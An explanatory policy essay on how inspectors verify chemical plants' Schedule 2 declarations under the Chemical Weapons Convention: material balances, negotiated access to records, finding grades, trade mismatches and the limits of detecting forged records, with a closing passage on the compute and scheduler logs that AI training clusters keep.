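Neither the OPCW's Schedule 2 form nor the UK government's guide sets a threshold, in tonnes or as a percentage, below which inspectors may ignore a difference. Inspectors use the form to state that the verified activities are consistent with the declaration or to comment on any inconsistency. The instructions for counting stock at Schedule 1 facilities call for the precision of the measurement, but the Schedule 2 instructions do not, so a reader of the inspection report may see a difference of 0.8 tonnes with no indication of whether that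 is large for the plant.

Inspectors rely on explanations instead, and a good explanation is testable. If staff say the production meter reads 0.3% high, that error would have added about 0.72 tonnes to the recorded production, which accounts for nearly all of the missing 0.8 tonnes. Inspectors could check the claim against the meter's calibration certificate. An explanation such as "normal process losses" is much harder to check, unless the plant can show losses of a similar size in other years.

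Nuclear inspectors use statistics more formally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, calls the gap between the book stock and the measured stock "material unaccounted for". It calculates the gap's standard error from the measurement errors and tests whether the gap is too large to be chance. It also sets a target for the amount it wants to detect, which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. The chemical treaty's thresholds set no comparable target for missing material.

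A statistical test quantifies the limits of a material balance but doesn't remove them. The IAEA expects an accuracy of about 1% for plutonium at reprocessing plants, which separate it from spent fuel. At a plant separating 8 tonnes a year, that is a standard error of 80 kg. With the same false-alarm and detection rates as in the thiodiglycol example, a loss would have to reach about 260 kg to be detected, more than thirty times the target. The agency therefore also uses seals, cameras and shorter balance periods.

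Shorter periods would also help at the thiodiglycol plant. If it measured its stock every month, each balance would cover only 20 tonnes of production, and inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 0.8 tonnes with 95% probability. But false alarms would be more common. With twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest plant would have a 46% chance of at least one. A thief could also take 100 kg a month and stay well below the limit. Inspectors can't measure last year's monthly stocks themselves, so they could use this method only if plant staff had taken stock every month and kept the results.

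Without a published tolerance, OPCW inspectors have some flexibility, which is useful when plants differ so much in size and equipment. But two teams could treat the same difference differently, and a convincing explanation might persuade inspectors to accept a real loss that a statistical test would have flagged. Reporting the standard error next to the difference would partly address this without holding inspectors to a fixed limit.

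### Checking output against raw material

The balance tracks the declared chemical from the moment the plant records it, so inspectors have to use the raw material records to test the production figure. At 0.8 tonnes of raw material per tonne of product, as before, the invented plant should have used 192 tonnes of raw material to make its 240 tonnes of product.

This check is usually less precise than the balance because yields vary. Suppose the example plant's yearly yield has a standard error of 1%, on top of the 0.5% for production and 0.1% for raw material deliveries. The expected output is then uncertain by about 2.7 tonnes, and unrecorded production would have to reach about 9 tonnes for a 95% chance of detection. If the yield varies by 3%, as it might at a plant that often changes products, the detectable amount rises to about 24 tonnes, a tenth of the year's output.

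Inspectors can apply the same check to consumption. Suppose each tonne of thiodiglycol makes 1.5 tonnes of the next product. The 150 tonnes recorded as consumed should then have made 225 tonnes. If the plant made only 217.5 tonnes, that accounts for 145 tonnes of thiodiglycol, and the other 5 may have gone somewhere else. The material balance would not reveal this, because it subtracts the recorded consumption and still closes if 5 tonnes of that record are false.

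The OPCW's form also has a table for production capacity, which lists the declared and verified figures and the method of calculation. Capacity gives a much looser limit on output. If the invented plant could make 300 tonnes a year, it could have made 60 tonnes more than the 240 it declared, and inspectors would have to ask what the reactors were doing for the rest of the year.

### When both sides leave something out

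A more serious limit than measurement error is that the balance cannot detect material that is both made and removed without being recorded. Suppose the plant makes 5 extra tonnes one night without filling in batch sheets, and a lorry takes them away before morning without a ticket. True production is now 245 tonnes and true deliveries within the country are 60. The real closing stock is 12 + 245 − 150 − 60 − 30 = 17 tonnes, which is also what the recorded figures give. The two omissions cancel out, so the balance closes however accurate the meters are.

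The extra batches would have needed 4 tonnes of raw material. If the plant's records include those 4 tonnes, the yield will look about 2% worse than normal. With a yield error of 1%, the raw material check would catch this only a little more than half the time. If the delivery is also missing from the books, the raw material balance closes and the yield looks normal. Inspectors would then need evidence from outside the plant's accounts, such as the supplier's own invoice or traces of the extra batches in the plant.

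## How the escort team settles which records are shown

Inspectors need a plant's records to check its material balance. Plant staff produce the records while the escort team watches, and either can object to a request. The treaty gives inspectors a strong claim to see what they need, but it has no clear rule for settling a disagreement with the escorts over a particular document.

### The inspectors' right and its limits

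Part II of the verification annex, which contains the general rules for all inspections, allows inspectors to examine the records "they deem relevant to the conduct of their mission". That wording alone would leave the choice to the inspectors. But Part VII, which covers Schedule 2, requires the state to provide access to records only "as appropriate", and the Schedule 2 rules take precedence where they differ from the general ones. The annex doesn't define "appropriate" or specify who judges it.

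The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* takes "as appropriate" to mean as needed and as allowed by facility agreements, which states and the OPCW conclude for individual sites. On this reading, a facility agreement could bar inspectors from seeing a record they consider relevant. Inspectors could reply that the two rules don't differ, because access to a relevant record is always appropriate.

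Inspectors have a weaker right to see records at Schedule 3 sites than at Schedule 2 sites. According to *Chemical Industry Inspections*, the Indian National Authority's training manual for escort officers, inspectors may read records at Schedule 3 sites only if they and the state agree that it would help. At Schedule 2 sites the state must give them some access, so any disagreement is about which records they see and in what form.

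The treaty's Confidentiality Annex further limits inspectors to requesting only the information they need for their mandate. They must work in the least intrusive way that still lets them do the job effectively and on time, and they must consider any proposal the state makes, at any stage, for protecting secrets. The state may take whatever measures it deems necessary to protect confidentiality, provided it still demonstrates compliance. The inspectors' right to request information and the state's right to protect it can apply to the same document, such as an invoice that contains a quantity the inspectors need and a price the firm wants to hide.

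The treaty lets the state's representatives attend interviews and object to questions as irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists on a question, the team puts it to the state in writing and may note any refusal to answer in the inspection report. Part II has no matching procedure for disputes over documents. Inspectors would probably have to rely on the general rule for ambiguities, which requires the state's representative to provide enough clarification to resolve the point. If it remains unresolved, the inspectors notify headquarters in The Hague immediately and include it in their report.

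### Agreeing on access in advance

A facility agreement can settle some of these questions before inspectors ask for anything. The state and the OPCW have 90 days after a Schedule 2 site's first inspection to conclude one, unless they agree they don't need it. The Confidentiality Annex requires these agreements to cover access to records. Member states adopted the OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998) as the basis for them.

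A facility agreement governs access to a private company's files, but the company is not necessarily a party to it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility agreements* (2015) defines it as an agreement between the US government and the OPCW. Australia's chemical weapons law (Australian Government, 1994) requires the inspection plan and the conduct of an inspection to be consistent with any such agreement.

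Agreeing in advance on the types of record to be shown should save inspection time, but a detailed list can become outdated. If a plant changes its stock software or begins selling through a trader, its most useful records may not be on the list.

### The American system

In the United States, the State Department sends written notice of an inspection, and BIS separately asks the firm whether it consents and whether it wants an advance team to help it prepare. If the firm doesn't consent within four hours, BIS seeks an administrative warrant, a court order for a regulatory inspection. The OPCW may have given only 48 hours' notice, so the government could have less than two days to get the warrant. A firm can withhold consent even if its site has a facility agreement.

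A firm that consents agrees to provide access to any area or item at the facility, to staff for interviews, and to any records the inspectors need to complete their mission. The Host Team Leader, the official of the inspected state in charge of the escorts, decides whether a particular request is reasonable, for example when the inspectors consider an invoice relevant and the firm disagrees.

The records pass through the Host Team, so the escorts can also catch an unrelated price list before it reaches the inspectors. BIS advises firms to show the Host Team their declaration data in advance so that the team can plan how the inspectors will verify the figures.

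Even with consent, nobody may reveal to the inspectors technology controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American export rules for military goods and know-how, without government authorisation. This technology includes technical data on certain Schedule 2 chemicals, so the rule can apply to the substance under inspection. The inspectors could probably still see tonnages, which reveal little about how to make the chemical, but a batch sheet might also contain process instructions that the Host Team would have to cover. The firm must point out any controlled technology it knows of.

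The firm must also identify its own confidential business information. BIS promises to protect such information when it is irrelevant to the inspection, as far as the law permits, but won't treat it as confidential unless the firm has identified it. A firm that doesn't identify its customer list as confidential has little ground for complaint if an inspector reads it. This rule probably encourages firms to mark too much as confidential.

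### British and Indian practice

The UK government's guide tells firms that member states cannot refuse an inspection, and it doesn't describe a consent stage. The government's escorts must promptly meet the inspectors' legitimate requirements while protecting the firm's secrets and keeping the inspectors within the limits of the treaty. Inspectors, escorts and plant staff agree on the inspection plan together, and the escorts seek clarification for the firm when a request is unclear. The guide doesn't give any one official the power to decide whether a request is reasonable.

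This approach is cooperative, but firms that don't give inspectors sufficient access can be prosecuted under section 25 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The Act also makes unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under it a crime, with limited exceptions. This gives firms some protection against leaks within Britain.

Indian law requires an enforcement officer to accompany the inspectors, observe all their verification work and help clear up ambiguities. The treaty doesn't require escorts, and the US government notes that some routine industry inspections might take place without them.

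In its manual, India's National Authority tells its officers to set up a formal process when a disagreement concerns access or confidentiality, guided by the treaty and by decisions of the member states. Disagreements they can't resolve go into the inspection report for the OPCW and the national authority to settle later. The manual dates from when the treaty had 180 members, so current practice may differ.

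### Ways of limiting access to documents

The treaty's rules for challenge inspections list several forms of managed access, which are limits a state may place on what inspectors see. At Schedule 2 sites, those rules apply to areas outside the declared plants when there is no facility agreement. British and American officials still recommend much the same methods to firms preparing for routine inspections, where the Confidentiality Annex provides a more general right to protect secrets.

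| Method | How a firm might apply it to records | What inspectors could lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redaction | Black out prices or recipes on a page | Context, such as another product on the same invoice |
| Removing unrelated papers | Clear other products' files from an office | The chance of noticing an undeclared activity |
| Logging off systems | Close programs that don't concern the declared chemical | Knowledge of which other databases exist |
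| Admitting fewer inspectors | Let one inspector read a sensitive file | A second opinion on what it means |
| Random selective access | Let inspectors pick files from a larger set | The contents of the files they don't pick |

Redaction is the most precise of these methods because it can hide one column and leave the next readable. Its weakness is that someone at the plant decides what is irrelevant. An inspector can ask what kind of information is under each black mark or to see a few originals.

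Under the challenge inspection rules, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the concern in another way, for example by partly removing a cover from a piece of equipment. The equivalent for a document might be to uncover the column headings.

In random selective access, the firm limits how much inspectors see but lets them choose which part. The treaty describes it mainly for buildings, with inspectors choosing a given number or percentage to enter. In the UK government's version for documents, the firm may also edit the chosen papers to remove unrelated secrets. The method works only if the inspectors choose freely from a complete set, because a random choice can't find a file that staff have already removed.

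### A hypothetical request for invoices

The following invented negotiation takes place at the thiodiglycol plant from the previous section, which delivers 55 tonnes a year to domestic customers. If each load is 2.5 tonnes, the plant sends out 22 loads a year, so there are 66 invoices for the three years under review.

The inspectors ask for all 66. They explain that they need the quantities, which aren't in the declaration, to confirm that 165 tonnes left the site over the three years. They also want to check that the chemical went to real customers, because an invented buyer could hide a diversion.

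The sales manager objects that the invoices show customers' names and prices, which a competitor could use to undercut the firm. The escorts consider the prices irrelevant because the treaty doesn't regulate what the firm charges. The names are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. The state's declaration gives only the kind of recipient, such as another manufacturer or a trader, which supports the firm's objection, but inspectors can hardly rule out an invented buyer without knowing who the buyer is.

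The firm first offers to let the inspectors pick 12 invoices and read them in full. This would help them judge whether the invoices are genuine, but the material balance also requires the quantities on the other 54 invoices, which cover 135 tonnes.

The escorts then suggest a compromise. The firm will provide copies of all 66 invoices with the prices blacked out and the names replaced by codes, leaving the date, chemical, concentration and quantity visible. The inspectors will choose 12 invoices at random and compare the originals with the copies. Only one inspector will read the originals, with an escort present and the prices still covered.

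This gives the inspectors the full total and a reasonable test of the names. If five of the 66 invoices were false in a way the inspectors would recognise, a random sample of 12 would include at least one about 65% of the time. A sample of 24 would raise that to about 90%. The inspectors might reasonably ask for the larger sample, or accept 12 and also compare the coded copies with the weighbridge tickets.

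The compromise protects the customer list less than it appears to. If the firm has six customers who each received 11 invoices, a random sample of 12 invoices will reveal, on average, more than five of the six names. The firm then relies mainly on having only one inspector read the invoices and on the Confidentiality Annex, which forbids inspectors to record incidental information unrelated to compliance.

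If the inspectors accept, they add up the 66 quantities, check the 12 originals and return the papers. Their report must give the verified tonnage and list the records they reviewed, but it can omit the customers' names.

Suppose instead that the firm refuses to show any invoices, even with the names and prices removed. The escorts would probably look for dispatch notes or customers' signed receipts as a substitute. If the firm withholds those too, the inspectors have no evidence for 165 tonnes of deliveries and can't complete the balance. They may then record an uncertainty, a formal finding that they couldn't confirm one of the inspection's aims. In Britain, the firm could also face prosecution.

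An American firm that consented to the inspection would have agreed to provide the records the inspectors needed. If the Host Team Leader found the request for invoices unreasonable, the inspectors would have to do without them, but the resulting uncertainty would reflect badly on the United States. The leader would therefore have a strong reason to find a substitute.

### What may leave the site

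Reading a document doesn't entitle inspectors to keep a copy. They must take as little confidential information from a site as their work allows. When they give the state their preliminary findings, they must include a list of all copies and data they plan to take. The state's representative countersigns the findings to acknowledge them. In Britain, no document leaves without the site's full consent.

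Inspectors may contact OPCW headquarters in The Hague throughout their stay, so some information leaves the site before the inspection ends. The UK government asks firms to provide a fax line for daily situation reports. It also tells firms that they can ask for changes to sensitive business information in the draft findings and must agree to the report's confidentiality classification. Under the treaty, the OPCW must treat information as confidential if the state that supplied it says it is.

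Sensitive papers needed only for inspections of one site can stay locked up there. In the invoice example, the firm could store the redacted copies and the list of customer codes this way. The next inspectors could then consult the earlier evidence and might not need to repeat the whole negotiation.

Inspectors still remember what they have read. They must keep it secret even after leaving the OPCW, and in serious cases the organisation may waive their immunity from prosecution. But under the treaty, the OPCW is not liable if its staff breach confidentiality, so a firm that loses customers because of a leak may have nobody to recover the money from. The firm therefore has good reason to object before the inspectors read a document.

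### Why the parties usually compromise

An honest firm wants to protect its secrets, but it also wants the inspectors to finish quickly and report no problems. It can withhold prices at almost no risk, because inspectors don't need them for the material balance, but withholding quantities is much riskier. The UK government warns that routine use of managed access will cause suspicion and lead to further requests for information, so a firm that tries to withhold everything may end up disclosing more.

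The escorts want to protect the firm, since they will need its cooperation again, but their government also has to demonstrate its own compliance. The firm may object to showing a record, such as one that reveals a price, that inspectors need to complete the material balance. Escorts from a government with nothing to hide will then usually do better to press the firm to give way, because an unresolved uncertainty would affect the whole country's reputation and not mainly one company.

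The inspectors have to weigh better evidence against limited time. Half a day spent arguing about invoices would use up an eighth of a four-day visit. They also have to consider how the state might respond. According to India's National Authority, a state may object to an individual inspector at any time, except after the OPCW has notified it that the inspector is coming. An inspector known for unreasonable demands could therefore lose future assignments, but the same power could discourage inspectors from pressing when they have good reason to.

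### Whether escorts can shield a violator

The escorts' incentives are very different if the government itself is cheating, because they work for the government that submitted the declaration. They can attend every interview and, in the United States, see the requested records before the inspectors do. Escorts who knew about secret production could reject a revealing request as unreasonable, offer a substitute from the same false books, or prolong an argument until the inspectors ran out of time.

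Sensible precautions for protecting a valuable process can also help a violator. BIS suggests that firms plan inspection routes to avoid sensitive areas, or "hide in place" by not drawing attention to sensitive equipment. A firm could follow the same advice to hide an undeclared process, and the inspectors might never know to ask about it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids escorts to delay or hinder inspectors, and in challenge inspections a state may not use its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation. But the inspected state decides first what to protect, and inspectors have no power to force open a filing cabinet. If the state withholds access, they can report that but not what was in the cabinet.

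The main argument for escorts is that firms would cooperate much less without them. Governments have taken industry's concerns seriously. The UK government says it consulted the chemical industry intensively before the treaty took effect. The US government explains that states declare Schedule 3 production in broad ranges partly because firms are sensitive about exact amounts. It also defends the rule that the state or the plant takes the inspectors' photographs, saying the rule reduces the chance of pictures unrelated to the inspection.

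Governments can use warrants and prosecutions, so they don't have to rely entirely on goodwill. But legal force is better at producing documents than explanations, and inspectors need both. They arrive knowing little about the plant and depend on its staff to explain why 0.8 tonnes appear to be missing. A firm that didn't trust the inspectors or the escort team could comply with every order and still help very little. The US government notes that employees can't always be made to answer, because the Constitution protects them from incriminating themselves.

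This argument is convincing when a firm may be cheating without its government's knowledge, because the escorts can reassure the firm about its secrets and make it produce its records. The argument is much weaker when the government is part of the scheme, because the escorts would be helping to hide the evidence. In that case, inspectors have to rely more on evidence that the escorts can't prepare in advance, such as a batch the inspectors choose on the spot or an export figure that another country declared independently.

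## What discrepancies lead to and what forged plant records would have to get past

When inspectors find a figure in a plant's books that doesn't match the declaration, they ask the staff to explain it. If the explanation doesn't resolve the discrepancy, they list it in their preliminary findings as a pending issue. The team leader may say how serious it looks. But according to the preliminary form that the UK government reprints, the OPCW formally grades the issue in The Hague while preparing the final report. By then the inspectors have left the plant and can no longer check its batch sheets.

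### Three grades of finding

The mildest grade is a recommendation to gather further information for future declarations. It covers minor differences, such as an outdated address or the wrong owner. Suppose the company register shows that the invented thiodiglycol plant changed owners in March, but the declaration still lists the old one. The inspectors record the new owner's name, and the plant uses it in its next declaration.

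An issue requiring further attention stays open until the state acts on it, for example by submitting a corrected declaration. Suppose a clerk added up eleven monthly summaries instead of twelve, so the state declared 220 tonnes of production when the plant made 240. That would probably count as "considerably inaccurate", the British guide's phrase, although the guide sets no percentage. The batch sheets are complete and the material balance closes, so the inspectors know the true figure and have no particular reason to suspect diversion.

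An uncertainty means inspectors couldn't confirm one of the inspection's aims. The UK government's main example is a plant where inspectors can't calculate a material balance because records are missing or withheld. If the thiodiglycol plant lost a year's sales files when it changed software, nobody could show where 55 tonnes went. An honest firm that loses its files can therefore receive the same grade as one that hides them.

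The treaty requires the OPCW's Director-General to ask the state to clarify an uncertainty. If the uncertainty remains, or if the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council, the group of 41 member states that supervises the organisation. The British guide calls uncertainties very rare but says they attract a lot of attention, because they suggest to every other member that the state is not complying.

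None of the three grades means fraud. If inspectors caught a forged batch sheet but could still work out the true figure, they might record an issue requiring further attention. If they couldn't work it out, they would probably record an uncertainty. A forgery they missed would produce no finding.

### The figures for 2024 and 2025

The OPCW (2025) carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024:

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
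| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Ordinary chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

Across all 200 inspections, inspectors recorded no uncertainties. Eleven inspections led to issues requiring further attention, and 108 led to recommendations for further information. The OPCW didn't split these findings by type of site. The British guide says issues requiring further attention usually arise at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. Even if all 11 of those inspections were at Schedule 2 sites, they would make up about a quarter of the 42 inspections there.

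The OPCW's report for 2024 is dated November 2025, so on the same timetable its 2025 figures would come out in late November 2026. Britain's 2025 figures are already out in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), which lists five inspections, all completed without unresolved issues. None was at a Schedule 2 site, compared with three in 2024, so the British figures for 2025 contain no evidence about Schedule 2 records.

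At 42 inspections a year, the OPCW would take about five and a half years to visit all 229 Schedule 2 sites once. That is longer than the average interval between inspections in Britain. It is also longer than the period a records review normally covers, so some production would go unreviewed. The OPCW selects sites partly by risk, so riskier sites should get visits more often, but others must then wait longer.

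The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, then about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021. In March 2026 the UK government still called for a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

A single year with no uncertainties is limited evidence of honesty. Suppose five of the 229 sites were cheating so clumsily that any visit would have ended in an uncertainty. If the OPCW had picked its 42 sites at random, it would have missed all five about 36% of the time. Even with 14 such sites, it would have missed them all about 5% of the time. Several clean years in a row would be better evidence, and selecting sites by risk should also help. But neither would expose a site whose forged records satisfy the inspectors.

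The OPCW's draft for its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) nevertheless claims that the organisation's verification work ensures that nobody diverts scheduled chemicals to illicit uses. The inspection figures can't support a claim that strong, but they do show that inspectors compare declarations with what they find on site closely enough to recommend changes after more than half their visits. Anyone forging plant records would therefore have to expect inspectors to read them.

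### Comparing exports with imports in The Hague

The OPCW can also check trade figures without visiting a plant. States break down their declared imports and exports by partner country, so each international shipment should appear in two governments' declarations. If one state declares exporting 30 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a neighbour, the neighbour should declare importing 30 tonnes. A plant that invented an export to hide a diversion would need the importing country to declare a delivery that never arrived.

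The two sides' declarations usually disagree. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals to one another, 807 of them above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807 (70%), involving 89 states. It did not report the causes, the tonnage of the differences or how the discrepancies split between the two Schedules. Schedule 3 trade that year was about 569,000 tonnes, compared with 9,300 tonnes for Schedule 2, so many of the discrepancies may concern the less dangerous Schedule 3 chemicals.

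Most of these discrepancies probably have mundane causes. If a load leaves on 20 December and arrives on 8 January, the two countries record it in different years. One government may count the full weight of a 95% solution while the other counts only the chemical in it. If the goods pass through a port in a third country, the exporter may name that country as the destination while the final buyer names the original seller. Some importers may not know that a product sold under a trade name contains a scheduled chemical.

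Governments collect the data differently, which can create a mismatch even when every firm reports correctly. Britain collects figures from firms that trade any amount of a Schedule 2 chemical. If ten British firms each export 400 kg to the same country, Britain will declare 4 tonnes. If that country's government asks only importers of more than a tonne to report, it might declare nothing.

Trade in Schedule 1 chemicals shows that the comparison can work. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the exporting and importing states had notified and declared 28 of them. But these transfers are few, and the treaty requires both governments to notify each one in advance. Matching Schedule 2 trade shipment by shipment would take much more work, since the yearly declarations contain only totals.

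For now, a false export would be one mismatch among hundreds. Even if the OPCW followed it up, the totals would identify only a pair of countries, not a plant. Another firm's mistake in the opposite direction could also cancel it out. The comparison also leaves out domestic sales, which make up 55 of the 85 tonnes that leave the invented plant each year.

The comparison is still valuable because a government that is helping a plant to cheat can change its own export figure, but it can't change what another country has declared unless that country agrees. Reducing innocent mismatches would make forgery harder, because a false figure would stand out more.

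### What a forger would have to make agree

Suppose the managers of the thiodiglycol plant want to divert 5 tonnes a year. They make 196 batches of 1.25 tonnes, four more than the 192 they need for legitimate use, and send the extra product away in two lorries. They could record the four batches as spoiled and burnt in the plant's incinerator, or they could leave them off the books altogether. Each method creates different problems:

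| Evidence | Four batches falsely recorded as burnt | Four batches left off the books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch sheets and laboratory results | Invent four failures | Leave no sheets and no gap in the numbering |
| Raw material purchases | No change needed | Hide 4 tonnes, or accept a yield about 2% worse |
| Control-room history and tank levels | Show the product going to the incinerator | Erase four reactor runs and the transfers that followed |
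| Downtime records | No change needed | Account for about a week of reactor time |
| Waste and emissions | Show signs of 5 tonnes having been burnt | Hide the waste from four batches |
| Energy use | Show fuel for the incinerator | Hide about 2% of the energy for the year's batches |
| Gate, weighbridge and carrier records | Hide two lorry loads | Hide two lorry loads |
| Staff accounts | Get staff to support four invented failures | Get staff to deny that the batches existed |

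The claimed burning would be hard to fake convincingly because thiodiglycol contains sulphur. Burning 5 tonnes of it would produce about 2.6 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The plant's emissions records should show the gas, or its purchasing records should show the chemicals used to absorb the gas. A forger who thought only about the batch sheets and the material balance could easily overlook this. But inspectors would also have to think of checking it, and they may have only a few hours to review the records.

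Timing also makes forgery difficult. By the time the OPCW announces an inspection, the state has already declared the earlier years' figures, and the plant has about 48 hours to prepare. Staff could alter a few papers in that time, but they would struggle to rewrite three years of batch sheets, stock entries, laboratory results and control-room data so that they all match. A competent forger would make the false entries on the day of each event, so the short notice would matter much less.

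Energy use is a weak check on a diversion this small, because a plant's electricity use can easily vary by more than 2% between a mild year and a cold one. Electricity bills are also not among the documents that the OPCW and the UK government advise Schedule 2 plants to prepare, so inspectors would have to ask for them specifically. The bills would be more useful for a separate building with its own meter, such as a supposedly empty workshop, which should use little power.

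Records held by other firms, such as a haulier's journey log or a real customer's delivery records, are harder to forge, but inspectors may not be able to get them. The inspection mandate names one plant site, so inspectors can't simply go to the haulier and ask for its files. An honest national authority could check with the other firm on their behalf. It could also compare an alleged sale with the customer's report to the government, although a customer that had only stored the chemical might have no consumption to report.

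If the government is part of the scheme, it might also be able to produce false records from domestic hauliers and customers. The most useful outside evidence would then probably be records from abroad, such as a foreign supplier's invoices for raw materials.

It is hard to predict whether interviews with staff would expose a forgery. An operator who has made up a batch failure may not be able to describe what went wrong, but escorts attend the interviews, and a frightened employee may keep quiet. The risk to the forger grows with the number of people involved, who at the invented plant would include at least some operators, a laboratory technician, a stock clerk and the people who loaded the lorries.

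Chemical samples would reveal very little about the missing 5 tonnes. A sample can identify which chemicals are present, but inspectors would expect to find thiodiglycol at a plant that makes it, and a residue can't show whether the year's output was 240 tonnes or 245. Samples would be much more useful if the plant had turned the thiodiglycol into mustard gas on site, because traces of the agent or its breakdown products might remain. Samples from the plant wouldn't show a conversion done elsewhere.

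Inspectors took samples in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, and the OPCW reported none in 2021 or 2022. A firm that knew this might reasonably worry more about the records review than about sampling.

### Altering figures and leaving work out

The records review is better at catching false entries than omitted ones. In the burning scheme, the plant would have 588 batch sheets for three years, 12 of them false. If inspectors picked 50 sheets at random, they would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one false sheet. They could do better by asking for the sheets for every failed batch. Each failed batch should also have a laboratory result, a waste record and an incinerator log, so the forger would have to make all of these agree with the false sheet.

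If the plant left the four batches off the books, inspectors could read every remaining sheet and find nothing wrong. The two omissions would also cancel out in the material balance. Inspectors would have to notice the extra raw material, the unexplained week of reactor time or some physical sign of the work. Their chances would be even worse if the plant did the work in a separate building with its own staff and suppliers.

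Some alterations are harder to catch than this comparison suggests. If the managers set the production scale to read 2% low, operators would honestly write down about 1.22 tonnes for each 1.25-tonne batch, and the year's 245 tonnes would appear as 240. No sheet would look odd, and the control-room history would match if it took its readings from the same scale. Almost nobody at the plant would need to know about the fraud.

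Inspectors could detect the scale's error by asking staff to weigh a load of known weight. They might also notice that the yield was about 2% lower than expected, though ordinary variation could hide that. Records that all copy one scale's readings are no better evidence of weight than the scale itself, but a weighbridge ticket from another firm would be an independent check.

The review probably deters large diversions from declared plants much better than small ones. Hiding 50 tonnes a year at this plant would mean inventing 40 failed batches or concealing about ten weeks of reactor time, and the yield or waste figures would look strange. Hiding 500 kg would take less than half a batch, too little to distinguish from measurement error.

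### North Korea's plutonium declaration

The best-known case of physical evidence contradicting a state's declaration is nuclear. In its first declaration of nuclear material to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at Yongbyon in a single reprocessing operation in 1990.

IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing building and sent the samples for analysis. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows roughly when the reprocessing took place. By 1992, about 14% of the plutonium-241 in a residue from 1989 would have decayed, compared with about 5% in one from 1991.

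The residues had different ages, which indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had presented as the product, as it should have if all the plutonium and waste had come from one operation.

The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence analysts later estimated that North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs, which would be several kilograms. To narrow the estimate of the missing quantity, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites it believed held undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement.

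The americium method doesn't work for Schedule 2 chemicals. Thiodiglycol has no such built-in clock, so its residue can't show how many production runs a plant has carried out. Chemical sampling is better at detecting undeclared chemicals than excess production of declared ones.

Forgers of chemical records would also have to anticipate tests they may not fully understand. North Korea apparently didn't expect the IAEA to learn so much from dust. Staff at a chemical plant might likewise produce a perfect set of accounts but forget the sulphur dioxide, or a residue in a disused pipe. Even escorts who were helping to cheat would find it harder to remove every such trace than to prepare documents.

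The case also shows that following up a discrepancy depends on access. The first samples gave the IAEA good reason to ask for more, but it couldn't make North Korea open the waste sites. OPCW inspectors who found a suspicious residue would also need the state's cooperation to investigate it.

### Public evidence of forged Schedule 2 records

Neither the industry section of the OPCW's report for 2024 nor the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's report for 2025 mentions a forged record from a Schedule 2 plant. This is weak evidence that forgery is rare, because both reports mostly count inspections and findings, without describing individual cases at industrial plants. If inspectors had caught a false batch sheet in 2024, it might appear only as one of the 11 issues requiring further attention. Court cases or press reports could also describe a forgery that these reports leave out.

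The OPCW has published more about Syria, whose former government hid parts of its chemical weapons programme. Syria amended its first declaration 20 times as the OPCW pressed it about gaps and inconsistencies. The amendments included a weapons production facility and work with six previously undeclared warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still unresolved.

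One of Syria's unresolved problems involved a Schedule 2 chemical that inspectors detected in November 2018 at a government research centre in Barzah. The chemical belongs to the same treaty entry as the flame retardant dimethyl methylphosphonate. Six years after the detection, Syria still hadn't given the OPCW the technical information it needed to close the matter. The OPCW hasn't said that anyone forged plant records to hide the chemical. The Barzah inspections came under a special decision that gave inspectors unfettered access to every room in every building, far more than they can expect in a routine inspection of a Schedule 2 plant.

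## What compute, scheduler and training logs record, and whether they can be balanced

Like chemical plants, companies that train AI models keep routine records so they can share out expensive equipment, bill its users and find out what broke. They train on clusters, which are groups of thousands of AI chips linked by fast connections in a data centre. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100. No treaty yet gives inspectors the right to read a cluster's records, but researchers have proposed several ways to use them. The records are good evidence of how much computing took place but much weaker evidence of its purpose.

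### The records a cluster keeps

| Record | Who or what writes it | What it can show | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip inventory | The owner's staff | Which chips the site holds, by model and serial number | What the chips did |
| Scheduler log | The software that assigns jobs to chips | Which account held how many chips, and for how long | What the program calculated |
| Chip telemetry | Monitoring software from the chip maker | Whether a chip was busy, how hot it ran, how much power it drew | Whose model it was working on |
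| Power readings | Meters on servers or the building | Total electricity use | The kind of work |
| Cloud bills | The cloud provider's accounts department | How many chip-hours a customer paid for | How the customer used them |
| Training log | The developer's own training program | Steps, tokens, loss and restarts of one run | Any run the developer chose not to log |
| Checkpoint | The developer's own training program | The model's weights at one moment | How many chips produced them, and when |

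Slurm, for example, is a free scheduler that many supercomputers and AI clusters use. Its accounting database has an entry for each job, with fields such as JobID, User, Account, JobName, Submit, Start, End and Elapsed. The NodeList field names the servers the job ran on, AllocTRES (allocated trackable resources) includes the number of chips, and State shows whether the job finished, failed, ran out of time or lost a server. If AllocTRES lists 1,024 GPUs and Elapsed shows 72 hours, the job was allocated 73,728 chip-hours.

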